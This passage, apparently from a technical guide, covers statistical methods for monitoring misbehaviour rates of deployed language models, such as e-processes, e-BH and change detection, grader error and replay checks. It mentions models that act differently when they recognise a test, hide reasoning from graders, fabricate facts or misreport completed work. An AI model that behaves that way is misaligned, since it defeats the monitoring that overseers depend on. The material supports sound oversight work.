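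The main danger is that a weak auditor misses a real problem. The fixed sampling plans often passed a system that had the planted weakness, and a reader could mistake that result for proof that the system was sound. No valid test can confirm a pass before the auditor has used the whole budget, because a strategy that has found nothing so far might still succeed. Rare misbehaviour can be hard to find even when the auditor chooses the best subgroup. If a behaviour with an overall rate of 10 per 100,000 occurs entirely within 5% of conversations, its rate there is 200 per 100,000, so the auditor would expect one case in every 500 samples from that subgroup.

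### Changes that come late

An e-process loses wealth while the model behaves well, and must regain it before it can raise an alarm. At the tolerated rate, the bet on a doubling typically multiplies the wealth by about 0.74 every 10,000 turns, so after 500,000 turns the wealth is roughly 0.0000002. If the rate then doubles, for example because of a new system prompt, the alarm takes about 480,000 further turns on average instead of 84,000. Timans and colleagues derive the same pattern for their method, whose worst-case delay grows in proportion to the time before the change.

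Using only recent observations would shorten the delay, but they warn that it makes false alarms more likely. Holding back part of the stake for later is safer. Suppose the developer starts a new bet every 100,000 turns, with shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, as in the alpha-spending schedule used earlier for releases. The sixth bet starts after 500,000 turns with 1/42 of the stake. It has to grow 840-fold to bring the total to 20 by itself, which takes about 180,000 turns if the rate has just doubled. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use the same idea to allow for auditors who need time to find a weakness, and it improved their best method's power. The delay still grows slowly as the deployment ages. E-detectors, which the next section covers, remove that growth by replacing the 5% lifetime guarantee with a limit on how often false alarms occur.

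### Late and corrected labels

The betting formulas assume that labels arrive in the order the responses were sampled. In practice, a grader may flag a response at once while a person confirms it days later. This delay postpones the alarm, but the test remains valid if the developer processes responses in sampling order. Processing them in the order their labels arrive can invalidate it. Suppose reviewers confirm flagged responses immediately, while a week's clean responses wait in a queue. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sample averaged about 27,000 conversations a week. Leaving that many clean responses out of the count multiplies the wealth by e^2.7, or about 15, which is most of the way to an alarm.

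Labels can also change after the developer has used them. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example from vaccine surveillance in which a third of events should fall in the weeks just after vaccination if the vaccine is harmless. The first four events all fall in those weeks. The probability of this with a harmless vaccine is 1.2%, so the analyst raises an alarm. A later correction moves one event outside those weeks. The probability of three or more out of four is 11%, so the corrected data would not have justified an alarm.

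Silva and Maro decide in advance how many events later corrections might remove, then set the thresholds high enough to keep the error rate below 5% even if that many are removed. For the e-process, the developer can subtract that number from the count before calculating the wealth. If reviewers might overturn up to three flags, an alarm after 200,000 turns requires 37 events instead of 34. Silva and Maro criticise the common practice of restarting surveillance after a correction as if the analyst had not yet used any of the error budget.

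### What the guarantee covers

The 5% applies to one null hypothesis, here that this grader flags responses in this traffic at a rate of at most 10 per 100,000. An alarm is evidence against that whole statement, so it can come from a worse model, a different mix of users or a stricter grader. A later section covers how to tell these causes apart. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of US vaccine monitoring in which an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. The raw data showed strong trends over time in recorded seizure rates, probably because the clinics had begun to record more seizures, and a correct allowance for weekly looks could not fix that.

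The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the rate has not risen. If the tolerated rate is 10 per 100,000 and the true rate is 13, the wealth from the bet on a doubling typically shrinks over time, so monitoring can run for months without an alarm even though the rate is 30% above the tolerated level. A developer who reports that monitoring "found no increase" should also publish the current confidence sequence, which shows how large an increase is still consistent with the data.

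## Monitoring many behaviours at once with no end date

A developer that tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour can run a separate e-process for each, but every added category raises the chance of a false alarm. The developer therefore needs a multiple-comparisons correction that stays valid however often anyone checks the results. If the product stays in use for years, the method also has to detect changes that come late.

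### Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced e-BH, which applies the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) rule to e-values. The analyst sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest r for which the r-th is at least K/(αr), and declares a change in the top r categories.

With 20 categories and a false discovery rate (FDR) of 10%, e-BH needs an e-value of at least 20/0.1 = 200 to declare a change in one category alone. For two categories, each e-value must be at least 100, and for five, at least 40. If the two largest e-values are 150 and 110, e-BH declares a change in both categories, although neither e-value would be large enough on its own.

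To prove this, suppose the analyst declares N changes. Each false declaration adds 1/N to the false share of the list. Every declared category has an e-value E of at least K/(αN), so 1/N is at most αE/K. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of the unchanged categories. Each of these e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the false share averages at most α.

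The average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the categories are related, so e-BH works under any dependence between them. The same response can therefore count both as lying about tools and as misrepresenting work completion. Ordinary BH applies the same rule to 1/p, but this argument fails for it because 1/p has an infinite average when the p-value is uniformly distributed.

The e-BH guarantee comes with a loss of power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below the target, so it misses changes it could have declared. The guarantee also depends on the tolerated rates. Wang and Ramdas show that if an unchanged category's e-value averages 1 + ε instead of 1, the FDR limit rises from α to at most α(1 + ε). ε can become large in long monitoring. If the tolerated rate is 10 per 100,000 and the unchanged rate is really 11,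 the previous section's bet on a doubling has an average wealth of 2.7 after 100,000 turns, so a 10% FDR limit becomes 27%.

The higher threshold also delays detection. Suppose one category's rate has been 20 per 100,000 from the start, and the developer bets on that rate against a tolerated rate of 10 per 100,000. If this were the only category, a 10% error rate would require a wealth of 10, which takes about 66,000 turns to reach on average. With 20 categories, the required wealth is 200, which takes about 143,000 turns. At the 27,000 conversations a week in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sample, the wait grows from two and a half weeks to more than five. If the tolerated rate were 1 per 100,000 and the true rate 2, the wait would grow from about six months to a year.

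### When a change can come at any time

These waiting times apply if the rate was already high when monitoring began. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates*, similarly assume that each data stream has one fixed answer. Their method applies a BH-type rule to parallel streams and stops sampling each one once its question is settled. But a deployed model can behave well for months and then change, for example after a new system prompt, and by then an ordinary e-process has lost most of its wealth.

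Change detection began in factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, according to a survey by Halme and Koivunen (2026), *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. Two of its standard methods are the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which Page published in 1954, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure from the 1960s. Both multiply evidence by a factor L for each new batch of data. Suppose a developer grades 20,000 turns a week and tolerates 10 flagged responses per 100,000, or two a week. For a bet on a doubling, a week with k flagged responses has the factor L = 2^k × e^−2. Starting from zero, the two statistics are

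CUSUM: C_t = max(C_(t−1), 1) × L_t

Shiryaev–Roberts: R_t = (R_(t−1) + 1) × L_t

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R is the total wealth from placing a new bet of 1 every week and leaving all the earlier bets running. CUSUM is the wealth of only the most successful of those bets, and it switches to a new bet when the old one's wealth falls below 1. The next table uses invented counts from a rate that doubles after week 4.

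| Week | Flagged responses | Single bet from week 1 | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.19 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.81 | 9.4 | 27 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.87 | 10 | 30 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.8 | 44 | 134 |

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalises CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. An e-detector is a nonnegative running statistic M. If nothing has changed, its average value when monitoring stops is at most the average time spent monitoring, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. Shiryaev–Roberts qualifies because it adds a stake of 1 each week and fair bets do not increase the total on average, and so does CUSUM, because it is never larger than Shiryaev–Roberts.

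The average run length (ARL) is the expected time until the first alarm when nothing has changed. If the alarm sounds when M reaches b, the ARL is at least b, because M is at least b at the alarm and its average there is at most the average waiting time. A threshold of 500 thus gives an ARL of at least 500 weeks. When Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM both use this threshold, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts because it never detects a change later than CUSUM does. An analyst who knows the unchanged distribution exactly can often use a lower threshold for CUSUM.

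A long ARL adds little delay. Halme and Koivunen give the best achievable delay as roughly log(ARL)/I, where I is the average log evidence per period after the change. In this example I is 0.77 a week, so raising the ARL from 100 weeks to 1,000 adds about three weeks. The delay does not grow as the deployment ages.

The ARL is only an average. A rule that raises a false alarm in the first week half the time, and otherwise waits 1,000 weeks, has an ARL of about 500. An e-detector cannot do this, because Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that with threshold b, its chance of a false alarm by time t is at most t/b. For a threshold of 500, that is at most 10% over 50 weeks. Ramdas also shows that t can count samples instead of calendar time, so a week in which nobody graded anything need not use up any of the error budget.

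### A global alarm or a named category

A team monitoring 20 categories may want to know only that something has changed, or also which categories have. To detect that something has changed, it can use a global alarm that adds up weak evidence from many categories. To declare a change in hate, it needs evidence about hate itself, not just a rise in harassment.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, measured how much longer detection takes when a method also identifies which streams changed. They simulated 50 streams of normally distributed data and set every method to average about 1,000 observations before a false alarm (the ARL). When the mean of 25 streams rose by 0.4 standard deviations, a global method that sums the CUSUM statistics took 8 observations to raise an alarm, while their own method, which identifies individual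 streams, took 27. When only five streams changed, the figures were 37 and 44. A developer could use a global alarm to call in investigators when a new system prompt makes many behaviours slightly worse, but the alarm would not support a public claim about any one behaviour.

The same experiment shows that a method's ARL can be a poor guide to its risk of an early false alarm. Before the change at observation 101, two of the global methods had raised a false alarm in about 9% of runs, compared with 2.6% for the Shiryaev–Roberts version of the naming method.

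### Why a finite run length rules out ordinary FDR control

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case FDR of 100%. Someone monitoring many categories therefore cannot combine the two guarantees, a long but finite ARL and an FDR of at most 10% whenever they stop.

Suppose no category ever changes. A finite ARL means that the average wait for the first alarm is finite, so an alarm is certain to come eventually. If the user stops at that moment and reports the categories on the list, every entry is false. This happens in every run, so the FDR and the chance of at least one false declaration are both 100%. Raising the ARL from 500 weeks to 5,000 delays the false report but leaves both rates at 100%.

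This proof uses an ordinary stopping rule, the same one a team follows when it publishes a notice as soon as its dashboard turns red.

### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise in which the permitted error grows with the time spent monitoring. They define error over patience (EOP) as the largest possible value of

(FDR when monitoring stops) / (expected monitoring time)

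over all times at which the categories might change and all stopping rules with a finite expected duration. If the EOP is at most α and the expected duration is at most B, the FDR is at most αB.

A team that accepts a 10% FDR and expects to monitor for 50 weeks therefore sets α = 0.10/50 = 0.002 per week. It keeps one e-detector for each category and applies the e-BH rule to their values, a procedure called e-d-BH. With 20 categories, the threshold for declaring r changes is

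K/(αr) = 20/(0.002 × r) = 10,000/r

The proof is the same as for e-BH, except that an unchanged category's e-detector averages at most the expected monitoring time instead of at most 1. The FDR is therefore at most 0.002 × 50 = 10%. The next table gives the number of weeks one category needs to reach the threshold after its rate doubles, if evidence grows at the average rate of 0.77 a week.

| Categories declared | e-BH threshold, 10% FDR | e-d-BH threshold, EOP of 0.002 | Weeks to reach the e-d-BH threshold |
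|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10,000 | 12 |
| 2 | 100 | 5,000 | 11 |
| 5 | 40 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 500 | 8 |

A developer monitoring only this category at the same EOP would need a value of 500, so monitoring 20 categories adds about four weeks when only one of them changes.

The 50-week limit applies to the expected duration of monitoring under the team's own stopping rule. A firm end date at week 50 meets this limit, even if the team may stop earlier for any reason. Waiting for the first declaration with no end date exceeds it, because the wait averages at least 1/0.002 = 500 weeks if nothing changes. The upper bound on the FDR is then 100%, which agrees with the impossibility result.

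Real changes weaken the protection against false declarations, because they lower the threshold for the other categories. If at most four categories ever change, the guaranteed average wait for the first false declaration is 100 weeks instead of 500. A team that wants to limit the number of false declarations can require 10,000 in every category. This version, e-d-Bonferroni, allows an average of at most 0.002 false declarations per week, however many real changes there are.

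Both guarantees apply to the list of flagged categories at the moment of stopping, not to a cumulative record of everything the dashboard has ever flagged. A category can leave the list if the evidence for it weakens. The theory also allows only one change per category, so it does not cover a rate that rises after one system update and falls after the next.

### When one category gives advance notice of another

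The proofs also assume that each category's evidence remains valid when the decision to stop can depend on data from all the categories. An e-process built from one category's data may not satisfy this assumption. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, give a small counterexample. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of it on heads at each toss of a fair coin, so each toss multiplies the wealth by 1.5 or 0.5. A second stream of data shows the result of the next toss in advance. After the first toss, the gambler continues if the next toss will be heads and stops if it will be tails. The final wealth is equally likely to be 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5. The average is 1.25, which exceeds 1, so the stopped wealth is no longer an e-value.

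Delayed labels could cause the same problem in release tracking. Suppose a model immediately labels responses for lying about tools, while people take a week to label the same responses for misrepresenting whether work was finished. The early labels then give some information about the later ones. The developer should update all the categories together, using only responses that have all their labels.

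One category's count can also help predict another category's later rate. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, might raise the rate of extremism one week and hate the next. The rate of hate could then be within the tolerated level given its own history, but above it given last week's extremism count. The tolerated rate therefore has to hold given everything the team has seen in every category. A single response that falls into two categories doesn't cause this problem, because neither label arrives before the other.

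If a developer cannot rule out such leaks, Wang and colleagues suggest shrinking the evidence. One valid adjustment replaces the highest wealth so far with its square root minus 1, so the wealth must have reached about 40,000 to count as 200. Another of their results allows a smaller correction. Without any adjustment, the leak can multiply the FDR limit of e-BH by at most the Benjamini–Yekutieli divisor, which is 3.6 for 20 categories. Dividing the FDR target by 3.6 in advance offsets this and raises the threshold for a lone category from 200 to about 720. The result applies to e-processes, so this correction does not work for e-detectors.

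### How the alternatives perform

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared e-d-BH with methods that control error in other ways. Each simulation followed 100 independent streams for up to 400 observations, and monitoring stopped at the first report. In one setting no stream changed, and in another, half the streams changed at observation 251. All the methods had a nominal error rate of 5%.

| Method | FDR, no changes | FDR, half change | Real changes in first report | Delay after the change |
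|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.0 | 29 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.1 | 30 |
| CUSUM with BH at each fixed time | 90.6% | 81.6% | 0.6 | 12 |
| The same, adjusted for 400 looks | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 39 |
| Bayesian, strict rule | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.8 | 33 |
| Bayesian, average rule | 94.9% | 91.9% | 0.1 | 14 |

The delays exclude runs with a report before the change, which flatters the methods that often reported too early.

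The third method controls the FDR at each fixed time. When there were no changes to detect, its FDR was about 5% at observations 100, 200 and 400, as intended. But it had many chances to make a false declaration, and stopping at the first one gave an FDR of 91%. Fixed-time control suits a developer that publishes on dates set in advance, such as the first day of each quarter, and never reports early because of what the dashboard shows.

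Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution for when each category will change, then calculate the probability that it has already changed. The two in the table assumed that half the streams never change and that the rest change after 100 observations on average. The strict rule requires strong evidence for every stream it declares, while the average rule limits only the average probability of error across the declared streams. When the simulated changes followed the prior, the average rule had an FDR of 3.8% and reported 26 observations after the first change, compared with 53 for e-d-BH. It failed in the table, where the changes did not follow the prior, which shows how much it relies on that assumption. A developer can use the date of a planned system prompt update to set the prior, but has little basis for predicting when users will discover a new jailbreak.

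The first report usually identifies only one or two of the changed streams. In a separate simulation with 50 changes, e-d-BH took 77 observations to identify 80% of them, and e-d-Bonferroni took 112. Running a Shiryaev–Roberts chart on each stream, with no correction for the number of streams, took 68 observations but raised at least one false alarm in 97% of runs where no stream changed.

Most of these experiments used normally distributed data, so they are weak evidence about rare events. The closest to release tracking used counts in 20, 100 or 500 streams, where a change multiplied the expected count by 1.75. Half the streams averaged about one event every seven periods before the change. Many changes in those streams were still undetected 100 periods later. The simulations also gave the detectors the true size of the change, which a real monitoring team would have to guess or cover with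 several bets.

### Occasional false alarms or ever slower detection

A team that wants an ordinary FDR limit at every possible stopping time can use e-BH with e-processes. If nothing ever changes, the chance that the team ever declares a change is at most 10%. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a version that divides the initial stake among all possible starting weeks, in the same shrinking shares as in the previous section (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on), so later changes need more evidence. Limiting the FDR at fixed times also requires a rising threshold, which for a lone category in this example is 200 times the number of weeks so far.

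The next table shows roughly how long each method would take to detect a doubling of the rate in one of 20 categories, using the earlier example of 20,000 turns a week and a tolerated rate of 10 per 100,000. The estimates assume that the evidence grows at its average rate and, except in the first row, count only the bet that starts with the change.

| Method | Guarantee | Change at the start | Change after 50 weeks | Change after 200 weeks |
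|---|---|---|---|---|
| One e-process, never restarted | 10% FDR whenever monitoring stops | 7 weeks | 47 weeks | 166 weeks |
| E-process with shrinking shares | 10% FDR whenever monitoring stops | 8 weeks | 17 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Fixed-time FDR | 10% FDR on dates set in advance | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 14 weeks |
| e-d-BH | 0.2% FDR per expected week | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |

An e-process that never restarts is a poor choice for a long deployment. Shrinking shares remove most of the delay, but the remaining delay still grows without limit, as it must for any method that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 10%. Only e-d-BH is as fast in the fourth year as in the first, but it will eventually raise a false alarm if monitoring continues.

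For internal alerts on a product with no planned end, occasional false alarms do less harm than a delay of several months. The team should publish its α and the period it covers, because "10% FDR" is untrue if monitoring continues past the expected 50 weeks. A model that will be replaced after 13 weeks needs a threshold of only 2,600 for a lone category, which saves almost two weeks.

A public statement that a behaviour has become more common needs stronger protection against false alarms. The developer can use e-d-BH to choose which categories to investigate, then test a flagged category on responses collected after the alarm, with a fixed sample size and a separate limit on the false-alarm probability.

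## Separating a changed model from a changed measurement

Even if an alarm is confirmed on fresh responses, the model may not have become worse. The cause can instead be a change in the users, the instructions and tools around the model, the grader, or the definition of the category. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

These causes leave different traces, so a developer can often rule some of them out.

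| Possible cause | Typical trace in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different users or tasks | The change shrinks or disappears within each type of task | Run the old model on current traffic, or reweight the tasks |
| System-prompt or tool update | A step on the date of the update, often in the middle of a release | Replay the same conversations with the old settings |
| New grader | A step in many categories on the date of the switch | Regrade archived responses |
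| Redefined category | One category rises while a similar one falls by about the same number | Grade one sample under both definitions |
| Model recognises tests | Test results and production rates move differently | Vary the cues that reveal the test |

A system-prompt update is a rival explanation if the claim is that the new model's training reduced misbehaviour, but it is part of the change being assessed if the question is whether the product became safer.

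### Variation within one deployment

In OpenAI's data, the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median variation between adjacent deployments, even excluding weeks with less than half the median sample size. Above the 75th percentile, variation between deployments was larger. A typical difference between two releases is therefore no bigger than the differences that arise without a new release, but a very large one is more likely to come from the release itself.

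Williams and colleagues warn that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during deployment confound this comparison, because they changed the product while the model stayed the same. They also excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment. Sampling noise also affects the comparison. The median category had a rate of about 17 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2, or fewer than five flagged responses in an average week's sample. Chance alone gives a count that small a standard deviation of nearly half its mean.

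### What extra variation does to a test

The Poisson model assumes that flagged responses occur independently at a constant rate. If the underlying rate drifts from week to week, counts vary more than the model predicts, which is called overdispersion. The dispersion factor φ is the actual variance divided by the Poisson variance, and the usual correction divides a z-score (the difference in standard deviations) by √φ.

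In the earlier example with 500,000 turns per release, sexual content rose from 444 events to 551. Under the Poisson model, the difference of 107 has a standard deviation of √(444 + 551), or 31.5, which gives a z-score of 3.4 and a p-value below 0.001. If the variance is five times the Poisson value, the z-score falls to 1.5 and the p-value rises to 0.13.

A developer can estimate φ from weekly counts within one release:

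φ = [1/(w − 1)] × Σ (xᵢ − nᵢr)² / (nᵢr)

Here w is the number of weeks, xᵢ is the count in week i, nᵢ is the number of turns graded that week, and r is the rate over the whole release. Suppose the 444 events came from eight weeks of 62,500 turns each, with invented counts of 35, 73, 51, 82, 40, 61, 60 and 42. The expected count is 55.5 every week. The sum is 34.6, and dividing it by w − 1 = 7 gives a φ of 4.9.

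Eight weeks give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 20. Pooling the relative variation of several similar categories would make the estimate steadier. Neighbouring weeks also tend to be similar, for example because they share a system prompt. The formula then understates the uncertainty, and treating each prompt version as one period is safer.

Overdispersion matters less for the rarest behaviours. If the underlying weekly rate has a relative standard deviation of c, then

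φ = 1 + μc²

where μ is the expected weekly count. In the example c is about 27%. A category at 5 per 100,000 would have only three events a week, so the same drift would give it a φ of 1.2. Its main problem is still the small count.

The formula also shows why grading more responses from the same weeks helps little for common behaviours. Doubling the weekly sample in the example raises φ from about 5 to 9, so the z-score rises only from 1.5 to 1.6. Doubling the number of weeks would raise it to about 2.1. This is a weakness of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sample, which has 700,000 conversations but covers only about two weeks. If weekly rates varied by 27%, drift alone would give a two-week average a standard deviation of 19% and GPT-5.2's seven-week average a standard deviation of 10%. The comparison would then have a standard deviation of about 21%, nearly as large as the 24% rise in sexual content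 that OpenAI measured.

### Several events from one user

Repeated conversations by one user also break the independence assumption. Grading one turn per conversation does not prevent this, because a user can have many conversations. If users are independent and events are rare, the dispersion factor is approximately

φ = Σ xᵤ² / Σ xᵤ

where xᵤ is the number of flagged responses from user u. Suppose a sample has 26 flagged responses, of which 16 come from different users and 10 from one more person. Then φ is (16 + 100)/26, or 4.5, and the 26 events carry about as much information as six independent ones.

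The developer can count affected users instead of responses, or grade at most one conversation per user. Either choice gives heavy users less weight, which changes what the rate means. To keep the original rate, the developer can take each user's number of flagged responses under the new release minus their number under the old one, and call this difference dᵤ. With equal samples, the z-score is the sum of the dᵤ divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This also accounts for people who used both releases. Weekly counts usually capture much of the repetition already, so applying both corrections in full would correct for it twice.

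Clustering by user is a minor problem in a small random sample of very large traffic. If the developer grades one conversation in 10,000, someone with 100 flagged conversations contributes 0.01 events on average. Clustering becomes a serious problem when the developer grades most of the traffic, as it might for a small business product or a severe behaviour. Grouping by user does not help when many people copy the same jailbreak, but the resulting burst shows up in the weekly counts.

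### What replayed conversations can separate

OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates by replaying GPT-5.2 conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues split the forecast errors into two parts. They first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the misbehaviour rate with the rate in production. The model and conversations were the same, so the gap measured the difference between the replay environment and production. They then compared GPT-5.4's rates when replaying the GPT-5.2 conversations and its own, which measured the effect of different users and tasks.

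The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the calculator-hacking forecast, which was 21 times too low. The team suspects the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in production, and it has since fixed the problem. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two kinds of error can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a flat rate doesn't prove that nothing changed.

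A rate can move by roughly these amounts without any change in the model. Different conversations changed the rate by a factor of 2.5 in the worst of the 20 categories, but 14 of the categories changed by less than that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Replays can also help explain a past trend. The paper's replay rates appear to come from both models answering the same GPT-5.2 conversations. The table gives rates per 100,000 turns for five categories.

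| Behaviour category | Production, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Replay, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 12.3 | 7.3 → 7.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 100.3 → 92.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 → 63.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 |

Violent wrongdoing fell in both columns, which suggests that the model changed. Much of the rise in hate also appears in the replay. Sexual content rose in production but fell slightly in the replay, so the increase in production may have come from different users or settings. The same may be true of sexual content involving minors, though the replay also has sampling noise, and a real rise could be missed with counts this small.

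A replay is an imperfect control. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was about a third lower in replay than in production. The replay also regenerates only one turn, so it cannot show how users respond to a new model over a longer conversation.

### Grader errors at low rates

As in the noninferiority example, a small number of false flags can hide most of a change in a rare behaviour. Suppose that in every 100,000 turns, the grader correctly flags 5 and wrongly flags 20, so the measured rate is 25. If the true rate halves, the measured rate falls only to 22.5, a drop of 10%. If the true rate stays the same but a new grader wrongly flags 30, the measured rate rises to 35, which looks like a 40% regression.

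This grader agrees with the truth on 99.98% of responses, but four out of five of its flags are wrong, so overall agreement is almost meaningless for a rare category. Arawjo found that tests on raw scores from model judges produce too many false positives, and that for many numeric measures of agreement, this risk is highest when agreement with people is "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, checking agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, does not entirely remove the risk of false positives.

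Keeping the same grader does not guarantee a constant error rate either. Model judges tend to favour longer and more confident answers, so the same grader can make different errors on a release that writes in a different style. Some of OpenAI's categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, a response counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning could therefore appear more honest even if its answers did not change. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning from the grader roughly tripled the prediction error for concealed uncertainty.

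If the grader's error rates are known, the correction is

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

where f is the share of clean responses that the grader wrongly flags and s is the share of real cases that it catches. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example, subtracting 20 from 25 leaves 5. If the grader catches 80% of real cases, the true rate is about 6.3 per 100,000. When s and f are the same for both releases, the ratio of their rates does not depend on s, so a constant share of missed cases does not distort the trend.

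The grader's false-flag rate, f, is hard to measure accurately enough. In a random sample of 10,000 clean responses, this grader would make about two false flags. The 95% interval for two events runs from 2.4 to 72 per 100,000, which is too wide to correct a measured rate of 25 per 100,000.

Having people review the flagged responses takes much less work. Suppose the developer grades a million turns from each release, and the true rate halves. The grader flags 250 responses from the old release and 225 from the new one, a difference with a p-value of about 0.27. If reviewers check all 475 without knowing which release each came from, they confirm 50 and 25, and the p-value falls to about 0.005. Review also removes most of the effect of a stricter grader, because reviewers reject the extra false flags.

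This does not reveal cases that the grader missed. If people read 10,000 unflagged responses at random and find none, then by the rule of three there could still be up to 30 missed cases per 100,000, six times the confirmed rate. It is better to review more of the responses that nearly received a flag, or that a second grader flagged, and then correct for the oversampling.

### Combining human and model labels

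Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a much larger set of model labels. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to monitoring software, gives the estimate for one batch as

R = H + λ(G − G′)

In the human-labelled subset, H is the rate according to people and G′ is the rate according to the grader. G is the grader's rate in the remaining responses. The method uses only the human labels when λ = 0, and with λ = 1 it takes the grader's rate and adds the average human correction. The best λ depends on how closely the grader's labels follow the human ones. For continuous monitoring, GLIDE calculates λ only from earlier batches, so the result stays valid however often anyone checks it.

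This works poorly for rare behaviours if people label a random subset. If the grader with 5 true and 20 false flags per 100,000 misses nothing, the true rate is 5 per 100,000, and 10,000 human labels alone estimate it with a standard error of 7.1 per 100,000. Adding a very large number of grader labels reduces the standard error only to 6.3 with the best λ, about 0.2, and increases it to 14 with λ = 1. The squared correlation between this grader and the truth is 0.2, and Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2.

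The human-labelled subset should therefore include most or all flagged responses and a smaller share of the others. Each labelled response is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. If people label one in 50 unflagged responses, each missed case they find represents 50. A single such case can make up most of the estimate, which is another reason to label a larger share of responses where misses are likely.

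### Checks to run alongside a release

The most direct check is to keep the old model running. Suppose the old model had a misbehaviour rate of 20 per 100,000 in spring and the new one has a rate of 30 in summer, an apparent rise of 50%. If the old model's rate on summer traffic is 28, the new model is only 7% worse. The developer should assign users to the two models at random and apply the same grader and tool updates to both. If the old model is too unsafe to keep in service, the developer can generate its replies without showing them to users.

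Running the old model on a small share of traffic may not settle the question. If it handles 100,000 turns and its measured rate is 28 per 100,000, the 95% interval is about 19 to 40. Even if the new release's rate were known to be exactly 30 per 100,000, the ratio of the new rate to the old could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.6, so a 50% rise would still be possible.

When the grader changes, the developer should regrade archived responses from earlier releases. If the old release also goes from 25 to 35 flags per 100,000 under the new grader, the new grader caused the rise. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's results on OpenAI's difficult prompts because the graders had changed since its original system card. At these rates, a random archive of 5,000 responses would contain only about one flag, so the archive needs many previously flagged responses and near misses, along with a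 record of how often the developer sampled each kind.

Agreement on rankings is weaker evidence than regrading. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models answer the same public prompts and ranked them by how often a judge found misaligned behaviour. Replacing one OpenAI judge with another reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models. This suggests that the ranking is fairly stable, but a judge that flagged twice as many responses from every model would not change it. Two judges from the same company may also share a bias towards its models.

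Reweighting corrects for changes in how people use the model. Suppose companionship chats have 60 flagged responses per 100,000 and all other tasks have 10. If companionship grows from 10% of traffic to 30% between two releases, the overall rate rises from 15 to 25, even though the rate within each group is unchanged. To remove this effect, the developer multiplies each group's rate by a fixed share of traffic and adds the results. Using the original shares gives a rate of 15 for both releases.

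Reweighting corrects only for differences that the developer recorded. It cannot give an earlier rate for a new kind of task, and dividing a rare behaviour among many kinds of task leaves some with no events. A new model can also change the mix of tasks, as when a more capable release attracts riskier work. The developer should therefore report both the reweighted rate, which describes the model's behaviour on the old mix, and the raw rate, which describes what users now encounter.

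A fixed set of prompts keeps the mix constant, but it can become out of date. The public conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used date from 2023 and 2024. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with agents as in the other categories.

*WATCH* describes a method for monitoring a system over time that adapts to mild changes in the system's inputs and tries to diagnose harmful changes. The method distinguishes inputs unlike any seen before from a changed relationship between inputs and correct labels.

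Negative controls, which are measures that a change in the model should not affect, can reveal a problem the developer did not anticipate. One example is the share of users' opening messages that ask about self-harm. If it rises by 30% along with the rate of flagged responses, a change in who is using the model is a likely explanation. The developer can check the grader in a similar way by planting the same known cases in every batch.

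Behaviour categories can serve as controls if the developer names them in advance. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of concealed uncertainty and misrepresented work completion each changed by only about 1%. This is some evidence against a general change in the grader's strictness, but the effects of a stricter grader and a better model could have cancelled out. The evidence is also weaker because nobody had named those categories as controls in advance.

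### Models that recognise tests

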